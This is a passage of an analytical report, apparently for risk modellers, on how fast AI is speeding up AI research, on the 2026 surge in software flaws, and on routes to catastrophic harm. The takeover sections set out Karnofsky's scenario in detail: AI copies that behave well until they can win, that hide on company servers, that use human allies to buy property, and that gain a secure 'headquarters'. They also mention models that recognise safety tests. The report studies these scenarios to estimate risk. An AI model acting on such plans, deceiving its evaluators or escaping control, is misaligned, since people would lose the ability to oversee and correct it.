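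Another possibility is that part of the gain happened only once. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models appeared. The redrawn graph fitted the data well, and progress after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. This matters for forecasting because a jump from one larger model need not happen again. Dprkay still suspects that METR is right about the current pace and that the figure for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

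The 80% figure is less certain than the doubling. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

Critics have also questioned METR's independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writes that Anthropic commissioned the report and notes that the company was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

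Anthropic's earlier statements are hard to explain if it wanted to exaggerate its progress. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The distinction also mattered for safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

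A doubling in pace, mostly due to AI, is a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, but a poor one for the whole industry. The figure for all developers is a factor of 1.4, and Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration in its own research.

### How much extra research effort a doubling implies

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's estimates that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The same calculation for METR's wider range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

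Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. If nothing else changes, effective research effort has to grow 2.9-fold when λ is 0.5 and 5.9-fold when λ is 0.3.

Direct estimates of how much AI helps are mostly lower. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) collected several in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In April, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding four times as fast on average. In a study published in February, METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding was a twofold speedup, and coding is only part of research.

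Only the staff survey's figure reaches 2.9, and the survey is weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty estimating their own speedup.

Doubling effort would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4 at λ = 0.5. Either AI helped more by autumn than Kokotajlo thought in August, or λ is higher than 0.5, or causes other than AI explain more of the acceleration than METR guessed. The first explanation is quite plausible because models improved in the meantime, but the public evidence does not rule out the others.

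### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its pace of progress without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. If λ/β is below 1, AI help raises the pace for a while, but further gains depend on more chips or more people.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1. He argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially growing resources and that new ideas get harder to find. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

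Naam's estimate probably understates the loop's strength under full automation, because the data come from companies where people still do much of the research. If AI supplied a fifth of the effective effort and λ/β were 1, the measured strength would be 0.2, but the same loop would just about sustain itself once AI supplied all the effort. The estimate is therefore better evidence against a runaway acceleration now than against one after AI has replaced human researchers.

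Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because the pace of progress can double and then level off. A better test would be whether the speedup keeps growing while chips and staff grow at a constant rate. METR's public evidence covers only about a year and can't yet show whether this is happening.

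### When AI could take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its latest forecast on 10 November 2026. Its main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has reached, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In the forecast, Lifland and colleagues all say this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

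They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth of "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
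| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the dates is less impressive than it seems because the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data, and METR's assessment influenced the group more than any other source. When the group also required the model to show only a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the model's predictions moved later.

The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, all of them expected a harder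 milestone, a superhuman researcher, in 2027.

Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November, so METR's result was a good reason to revise the forecast. But the forecast moved by years in three months, largely because of a partly redacted report on one company, which makes it too unstable for a risk model to use as a single date. It would be better to use the August and November forecasts as two scenarios, where the November one assumes that METR's estimate is right and the trend continues.

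A modeller can also vary the pace directly. The earlier extrapolation put AI 22 months away from completing year-long software tasks at the current pace. If the pace doubled immediately and stayed at that level, the wait would fall to 11 months. At five times the current pace, it would fall to between four and five months, too short for a nine-month effort to pass and enforce a new rule.

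## Estimating the scale and severity of harm

Nine months without an up-to-date rule does little damage unless a person or an AI system can cause serious harm in that time. How much harm is possible depends on how it would happen, because predictions of a cyberattack, a takeover by AI systems or a wave of unemployment make different assumptions about AI, and each event would meet different obstacles in the rest of the world.

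In the table, an assumption counts as necessary if AI would add little to the harm without it.

| Route to harm | Necessary | Makes it worse | What limits it outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by people | Expertise in finding and using software flaws | Many copies; long-horizon planning | Repairs, monitoring, backups |
| Biological attack by people | Enough expertise to guide someone less skilled | Ability beyond today's experts | Materials, laboratory work, the attacker's patience |
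| Takeover by AI systems | Long-horizon planning, and expertise in tasks that confer power | Many copies, which become necessary if each is only about as able as a person | Chips, electricity, factories, human helpers |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Enough reliable copies to replace people who might refuse orders | Strategy better than any human's | Soldiers and officials, courts, factories, rivals with similar AI |
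| Economic disruption | Ordinary professional skill across many jobs, in cheap and plentiful copies | Ability beyond the best experts; long-horizon planning | Speed of adoption, law, demand for human work |

### Attacks by people who use AI

A person who attacks with AI's help can supply the aim and much of the plan, but usually lacks the skill. Amodei argues that this lack of skill has protected the world from biological attacks, because people with the motive rarely have the ability. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably trained for years and has a career to lose, and few people like that want to kill strangers. AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.

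A rough formula shows where AI's help matters:

expected attacks = people who want to attack × share who can try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. Tripling that chance would triple the expected number of successful attacks. Enabling ten times as many people to try would multiply the expected number by ten, even if AI gave existing experts no help. A test that compares AI with the world's best virologist can therefore miss most of the danger, which comes from AI's help to ordinary people.

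Large numbers of copies add little here because they can't speed up laboratory work. Obtaining materials is also an obstacle, though some of the checks on them are weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled a test order that a safety check should have stopped.

The objection that Amodei takes most seriously is that people who want to kill at random may not choose this method, because it could take months of patient work and the attacker might be among the first victims. He considers this weak protection, since some terrorists have spent years preparing. He seems right that motive alone is a poor safeguard, but the objection is a good reason not to assume that an attack will follow as soon as one becomes possible.

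Amodei thinks a contagious disease could kill millions of people, because it spreads by itself while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment. A cyberattack is much less likely to kill, and its victims can often restore their systems from backups. But one flaw in a popular program exposes everyone who uses it, and copies of an AI model can search for those users all at once. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. NBC also reported a break-in by AI agents in 2026.

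### What happened to software flaws in 2026

Software security is the best place to check these arguments against data, because companies count both the flaws researchers find and those attackers use. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as record-keepers clearing their backlogs and the first close inspection of many open-source projects.

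A published flaw was already in the software, where an attacker might have found it first, so a record year for published flaws could be a good year for security. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better indicator of harm. VulnCheck finds about 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 newly published ones. This is a ratio of two counts rather than the share of new flaws that attackers exploit, because attackers also start using old flaws. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck (2026) added to its exploited list in 2025, fewer than half had identifiers from that year.

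If attackers exploited a constant 1.4% of flaws, there would be 674 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,403 in 2026. The average flaw would be no more dangerous, but security teams would have to prepare for about twice as many real attacks.

In fact the ratio fell, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The fall didn't offset the growth in the total. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, 54% more than in all of 2025.

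Other counts show a change in the same direction but of a different size. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The lists have different standards of evidence, so a modeller should use the whole range.

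Earlier data looked more reassuring. In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws rose only 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. Attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help.

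The later figures weaken that conclusion. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If its November total uses the same method, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, or nearly 200 a month. The ratio barely moved because publication sped up by about as much. The 1.3% figure also mainly covers flaws that researchers found and reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to disclose that, so some AI-assisted attacks probably appear in the data without being labeled as AI-assisted.

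### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The harm also depends on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders fix it. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

Suppose users take R days to install the repair for a flaw, and the first attack on the flaw has the same chance of starting each day until it starts. If the median time to the first attack is T days, the chance that the attack comes before the repair is 1 − 2^(−R/T).

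| | Flaws that attackers will use | Median days to attack | Days to repair | Attacked before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 total, ratio of 1.4% | 674 | 120 | 60 | 197 |
| Total doubles, attacks come sooner | 1,400 | 80 | 60 | 568 |
| The same, with faster repairs | 1,400 | 80 | 20 | 223 |

The number of successful early attacks nearly triples although the number of flaws only doubles. Repairing flaws three times as fast undoes nearly all of the increase. But the calculation is too favorable to defenders. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports that attackers used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. At that rate, quicker repairs after publication would come too late for about 320 of the 1,400.

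Whether repairs are speeding up depends on who makes them. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software, and reports some findings to open-source projects itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, 217 of them marked as fixed. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Some reports were of little use; the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published.

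As Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026), the record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair, so it leaves out much of the good news. Microsoft's monthly security release averaged about 100 advisories before June and had 1,415 in October, one of which attackers had already exploited. A rich company can evidently repair flaws in its products about as fast as AI finds them. Small volunteer projects mostly can't, and large companies build their products on those projects' code.

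More defensive copies would not improve security in proportion to their number. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* identifies people as the bottleneck, because AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch. An attacker can exploit a single working flaw without anyone's permission, while a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on machines that keep patients alive.

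The similarity of copies gives defenders one advantage. In Anthropic's bug-hunting experiment, two groups of agents using the same model found many of the same flaws. If a developer first searches its code with a model and fixes what it finds, many of the flaws an attacker could later find with that model may already be gone. The advantage disappears if the developer doesn't make the repairs, and it shrinks when attackers get a better model than the developer used.

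Cisco's Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has searched through old code. If they are right, the most dangerous period is after AI has found the old flaws but before people have repaired them. Extending 2026's growth in a straight line would then overstate the long-run harm, while assuming a quick return to normal would understate the harm before then.

### Catastrophe without an AI that plans

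Software attacks show that serious harm doesn't require an AI with plans of its own. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no understanding of its purpose and relied on years of human planning and intelligence. Catastrophes might not require such an AI either. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that excels at hacking and persuasion but never chooses goals or plans ahead. Officials could decide whom to target, when to strike and how to stay hidden, and the system could carry out each step.

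The officials and their system together have all three of the properties in Carlsmith's definition, but the later steps of his argument are about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Those steps don't apply to a system that does exactly what its owner wants, so a modeller who multiplies Carlsmith's probabilities would leave this harm out.

The limits on harm also change when people do the planning. They have to communicate, spend money and trust one another, so police and intelligence services can use familiar methods against them. One person can direct only so many agents before decisions pile up. But this kind of catastrophe could arrive earlier, because people supply the judgment, where AI is weakest, and the AI has to supply only skill. Poor long-horizon planning is therefore a reason to lower the estimate for an AI takeover, but a much weaker reason to lower the estimate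 for deliberate misuse.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Most older accounts of an AI takeover relied on superintelligence. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together to do so. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first human-level AI soon has several hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.
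2. The copies can do highly paid work, such as research or financial trading. Their earnings pay for more copies, and their economy could come to rival the human one.
3. They obtain an "AI headquarters", meaning property where people can't easily switch them off.
4. From there they develop weapons, build robots and break into computers until they can overpower everyone else.

One objection is that software has no body. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could recruit people, operate machines remotely and pay for whatever else they needed. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, which most people would find alarming. The reply works for persuasion and finance but is weaker for manufacturing, because people on Earth would still have to build the factory, and each additional person involved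 could reveal the plan.

People could also switch off the servers, and Karnofsky admits that this makes a takeover harder. He expects the copies to behave well until they have a real chance of succeeding, much as most people in a country avoid hopeless revolts. Meanwhile, the copies could have human allies buy property in the allies' names, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He adds that a huge population of copies might fit into a fairly small space, possibly underground.

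The electricity needed makes that last suggestion doubtful for now. By the earlier rule of thumb, a million agents running a top model need one to four million H100 chips or their equivalent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use 0.7 to 2.8 gigawatts, about as much as one to three large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips do more work per watt, and an efficient open model might need only 70 megawatts, but that is still as much as a very large factory uses. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could run 2,500 to 10,000 of the most capable agents. For the next few years, hiding on a company's own servers looks much more feasible than running a secret base. This limit will not last long if the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year.

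The third objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of systems could dominate. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AI systems share goals that differ from humanity's and are willing to coordinate, because the contest is then between all the AIs and all the humans. But his argument from numbers can also favour people. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he describes a good outcome in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals. The outcome then depends on what share of the copies would join the attack, which the total number of copies doesn't determine.

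### Whether a takeover needs hundreds of millions of copies

A reader could also accept Karnofsky's conclusion but doubt that it depends on so many copies. A company that suddenly had hundreds of millions of new workers would struggle to use them. A new drug has to pass trials and a new machine has to go into production, however many researchers worked on the design. So the growth in steps 1 and 2 could be much slower than one would expect from the number of copies.

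A takeover might not need that growth, because governments could give AI systems the headquarters. If the United States and China each feared that the other would reach human-level AI first, both might build fortified sites with their own power supplies, staff them with people used to secrecy, and put AI in charge of weapons. AI systems that later turned against their operators would already have the headquarters that Karnofsky expects them to obtain by trickery.

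This version seems more plausible than the one in which copies first grow rich by trading. In this scenario, a thousand copies inside a military command system could matter more than a hundred million that write advertisements, so a modeller should count the copies with access to something important and consider how hard it would be to withdraw that access.

The severity of a takeover is also uncertain. In the same interview, Karnofsky doubts that it would necessarily kill everyone, since letting people live comfortably on Earth might take very little of the AI systems' resources. People would still have lost control of their future, probably permanently. A model that measures severity only in deaths could score that outcome as zero.

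### Why copies with a shared flaw differ from a human population

A country with a million officials is protected by the differences among them. Some are corrupt or cowardly, but most would refuse to join a coup. Copies of one AI model offer less of this protection, because a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them.

Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to betray an employer. Among 1,000 human guards who decide independently, about ten are willing, and the other 990 could oppose them. If the guards are instead 1,000 copies of a single model, with a 1% chance that training left a flaw that makes the model willing, the expected number of willing guards is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are willing and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

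Shared flaws also undermine safeguards that rely on several approvals. If three people must agree before a weapon can fire, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a traitor, the chance that all three are is one in a million. If three copies of an AI system replace them, and the system has a 1% chance of a flaw that would make every copy a traitor, that chance rises to one in a hundred.

Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Amodei warns that companies use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few base models. He also says that good AI systems might not be able to stop even a few bad ones if the technology makes attack easier than defence.

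The similarity between copies is also useful, because testing one reveals a lot about the rest and one correction can repair them all, which no government can do with its officials. This benefit depends on realistic tests, since a flawed model might behave well only while it is being watched. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, could recognize some of its safety tests as tests.

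Copies with the same flaw won't necessarily act together. In Anthropic's experiments, identical copies with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another. Predicting that every flawed copy will join a revolt also requires assuming that the flaw gives them all the same aim, or that they can agree on one without anybody noticing.

### When a small group seizes power

Dictators need people to arrest protesters, read intercepted letters and drive tanks, and these people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit on their power. The four tools that worry him most are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice.

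The necessary assumption for this route is that many copies can run in parallel, because they have to replace a large workforce. For much of the work, it would be enough for each copy to read messages as well as an ordinary policeman and never refuse an order. Superhuman strategy would make matters worse but isn't required, because the group can supply the long-term plan.

The hardware for AI surveillance already exists. If a government wanted AI to read 10,000 words a day from each of 50 million citizens, it would need to process about 670 billion tokens a day. A small model with 10 billion active parameters would need 1.3 × 10^22 operations to do this, which fewer than 800 top-end chips could perform in a day at 20% utilization. Recording and transcribing speech would take more computation, but a modeller who assumes that surveillance requires many copies of an expert-level AI greatly overestimates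 the scale required. Collecting the data is harder, and depends on the law and on who controls the phone networks.

A group building a drone army needs factories, explosives and transport, so its dependence on human cooperation still limits it, at least until robots do the manufacturing. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with superior AI from conquering others. Such a country might find its opponents' submarines or interfere with their warning systems, or it might win through propaganda, without any clear moment for opponents to threaten nuclear retaliation. Even a stable balance between countries would leave each government free to repress its own people.

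Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He runs one of those companies and competes with Chinese ones, so his ranking warrants some caution. It is also less useful to a modeller than the number of people a leader would still need to persuade. If that number falls from 100,000 to 100, a coup becomes far easier to organize, and the resulting government could be extremely hard to remove.

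### When AI replaces workers

AI could disrupt the economy without anyone intending or planning it. If AI does ordinary professional work cheaply, employers can put millions out of work even though each makes a sensible decision. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also thinks economic growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, so this harm could come with great wealth.

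Past automation often raised employment in an occupation before reducing it. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work in an occupation and demand for the product grows by a factor of *D*, the number of jobs becomes *D* × (1 − *a*) times what it was.

| Share of the work AI does | Jobs left if demand is unchanged | Jobs left if demand triples | Jobs left if demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 150% | 500% |
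| 90% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Uneven AI capability protects workers as long as they do something AI can't. The last few percent matter most, since raising the automated share of work from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the remaining jobs. Machines took over nearly all farm work in the same way, and most farm workers' descendants found work elsewhere. Amodei doubts that this will happen as smoothly again, because AI is improving faster than earlier machines did and can do many kinds of mental work, so it may also take the new jobs that displaced workers would move into.

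This route affects more people than a cyberattack but does less lasting damage to each of them, at least where governments redistribute some of the gains. The harm becomes much harder to reverse if wealth gives a few owners political power, because governments then have less reason to help the people who lost their jobs.

### The case that slow adoption and ordinary safeguards limit harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known argument that all these routes are slower and easier to block than they look. They expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and power companies have particular reasons to adopt AI slowly, because their mistakes can kill people and regulators watch them.

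They apply similar reasoning to an AI takeover. Like a new employee, an AI system would have to prove reliable in many less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of a power station. If it seeks power in strange ways, people should notice long before it runs anything vital. Organizations can also limit what each system may access, keep logs and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machines.

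Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for crime. They would rely mostly on defences closer to the harm, such as email filters, software patches and controls on dangerous materials. They also expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, because developers can use it before releasing a program.

Some of the evidence from 2026 fits their view, since institutions did adapt to the flood of software flaws. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous ones within three days. According to Cornelißen, the curl project began handling less serious reports in public so that more people could help.

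Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays the effect on jobs. He agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why his jobs forecast runs to five years even though he expects powerful AI sooner. But he argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that new firms can replace those that don't adopt it. AI can also help companies adopt it, whereas electricity couldn't help factory owners redesign their factories.

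Slow adoption also doesn't affect everyone equally. A criminal needs no regulator's approval to use a new model, and the AI companies were the first to use AI throughout their own research. When attackers adopt AI quickly, hospitals' slow adoption makes the harm worse. The argument about proving reliability is weaker for copies that behave well until they have a real chance to do harm, since they would have a good record in minor jobs too.

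Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for economic disruption, where harm can't happen until employers adopt AI. It partly applies to an AI takeover, because people decide what AI systems may control, though military rivalry could lead them to rush those decisions. For cyberattacks, a modeller needs two adoption rates, one for attackers and one for the people who install security fixes.

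## Testing which assumption drives the result

A modeller can find out which assumption a conclusion depends on by calculating the harm for all eight combinations of the three assumptions being met or not met.

### Eight cases for an attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents to break into hospital networks and lock the computers. The figures here are made up, and a modeller with data would replace them.

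- Expertise: an agent gets into 20% of the hospitals it tries if the assumption holds. Otherwise it gets into 1%, the few that have left well-known flaws unrepaired.
- Planning: an agent can spend three weeks unnoticed in a network, find the backups and destroy them, so the hospital needs 30 days to recover. Without this ability, it locks what it can reach on the first day, and the hospital recovers in three days.
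- Numbers: the group can try 1,000 hospitals instead of 10.

The criminals can also do the planning themselves, but they have time to manage only ten break-ins. The table measures total harm in hospital-days. One hospital-day is one hospital out of action for one day.

| Assumptions met | Speed: time until computers lock | Scale: hospitals hit | Severity: days to recover | Hospital-days lost | Reason |
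|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 weeks | 0.1 on average | 30 | 3 | Ten tries rarely succeed, and the criminals can manage any break-in themselves |
| Expertise | 3 weeks | 2 | 30 | 60 | More tries succeed, and people still do the planning |
| Planning | 3 weeks | 0.1 on average | 30 | 3 | The AI does planning that people could have done |
| Numbers | 3 weeks | 10 | 30 | 300 | Weak agents get into 10 of 1,000 hospitals, just few enough for people to manage |
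| Expertise and planning | 3 weeks | 2 | 30 | 60 | With two break-ins, people don't need the AI to plan |
| Expertise and numbers | 1 day for 190, 3 weeks for 10 | 200 | 3 for 190, 30 for 10 | 870 | People can manage only ten break-ins, so agents lock the other 190 hospitals at once |
| Planning and numbers | 3 weeks | 10 | 30 | 300 | Weak agents seldom get in, so there is little to plan |
| All three | 3 weeks | 200 | 30 | 6,000 | Agents get into many hospitals and manage every break-in |

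Expertise alone adds 57 hospital-days to the loss and parallel copies alone add 297, but together they add 867, more than twice the sum. Planning adds nothing unless both of the other assumptions hold, and then it raises the loss from 870 to 6,000. A modeller who started with no assumptions and added each one separately would conclude that planning is irrelevant, so it is worth also starting with all three and removing each one separately. The loss then falls to 870 without planning, 300 without expertise and 60 without parallel copies.

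The number of agents matters most in this example, but a thousand are enough. A million would add little, because no country has a million hospitals. The importance of AI planning depends on how many break-ins the criminals can manage, which is not an assumption about AI. If they could manage 200 instead of ten, AI planning would make no difference in any row, so the size of criminal groups would be worth researching before another benchmark.

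The modeller estimates the overall loss by giving each of the eight cases a probability and taking the weighted average. If each assumption has a 50% chance of holding and the three are independent, the expected loss is about 950 hospital-days. If each still has a 50% chance but all three hold or fail together, the expected loss is about 3,000.

The three assumptions are probably partly linked. Better training can improve both expertise and long-horizon planning. A more capable model may also need more chips for each agent, so fewer copies could run on the same number of chips.

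### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise of his argument would be true by 2070, given that the earlier premises were true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

| Link | Probability | Carlsmith's main reasons | Product so far | Answer if this link were certain |
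|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | His own forecast, drawing on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and awareness are useful for many tasks, though specialized systems might do instead | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Goals are hard to control, but training and testing may remove much of the problem | 21% | 12.8% |
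| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but there should be smaller failures first | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Total disempowerment is far worse than $1 trillion of damage, and people may still respond in time | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very likely, though he had not thought about it much | 5.1% | 5.4% |

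Treating the only purely capability-based link as certain raises the estimate from about 5% to about 8%. Treating link 3 or link 5 as certain instead would raise it to nearly 13%. By this test, the conclusion depends more on whether people can make such systems safe and contain their failures than on whether they can build them.

But the test keeps the other probabilities fixed, and the systems' early arrival would probably change them. Systems built in 2028 would have 42 years to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline, while systems built in 2068 would have two. Early arrival would also leave less time beforehand for safety research, laws and international agreements. If it raised links 3 and 5 from 40% to 50% and link 4 from 65% to 70%, the answer with link 1 certain would be 13%. Accepting the AI Futures Project's November forecast would therefore mean treating link 1 as nearly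 certain and would be a reason to reconsider the later links too.

The other two capability assumptions affect several links. In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that a system that cares only about the next five minutes seems less dangerous but also less useful for long tasks. Long-range goals would therefore strengthen both the incentives in link 2 and the dangers in links 3 to 5. Large numbers of copies mainly affect link 5, where they could make a failure harder to contain.

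### Why he moved above 10%

Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why, starting from the same 8%. His figures implied that if people built machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding this catastrophe, but he expected to be much more frightened than that. By the time of the talk, he had raised his estimate above 10%, mainly by increasing the probabilities of links 2 to 5.

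The increase therefore came mostly from the probability of catastrophe given that the systems exist. Small changes to those four links were enough, since raising each by a fifth (from 40% to 48%, for example) roughly doubles their product. In the original report, Carlsmith tried low and high values for every link, and his estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

Other modellers can make little use of his explanation, because it depends on how afraid he expects to be, and he admits that fear can mislead people when a danger is close as well as when it is distant. He also doubts that he received enough new evidence to justify the change, and suspects that his first number was wrong.

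### What other people put in place of his numbers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. One reviewer, David Thorstad, is a philosopher who is sceptical of arguments for existential risk from AI. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also reviewed the report and gave their probabilities. The table compares some of the answers.

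| Forecaster | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

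These five nearly agree about link 1 but disagree widely about the rest. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people will build such systems, that the incentives to build them will be strong, and that safety will be hard. Their final estimate was still lower because they expected people to prevent or contain the failures. Evidence that AI is becoming more capable would do little to settle that disagreement. Other reviewers disagreed about link 1, with figures from 10% to over 99%.

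The overall figures are separate judgments, so they don't always equal the product of the figures for each link. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer. This can happen when a group combines its members' answers link by link, because people who give a high figure for one link tend to give high figures for others. A modeller who borrows a group's numbers should use its overall estimate, or multiply each person's figures together before combining the results across the group.

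Carlsmith has changed his view only a little in response to the superforecasters' numbers. He didn't find their written arguments persuasive, and he isn't sure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions decades away. That seems a fair reason to be cautious about their 1%, but nobody else has a proven record on such questions either.

### Whether multiplying many premises gives too low an answer

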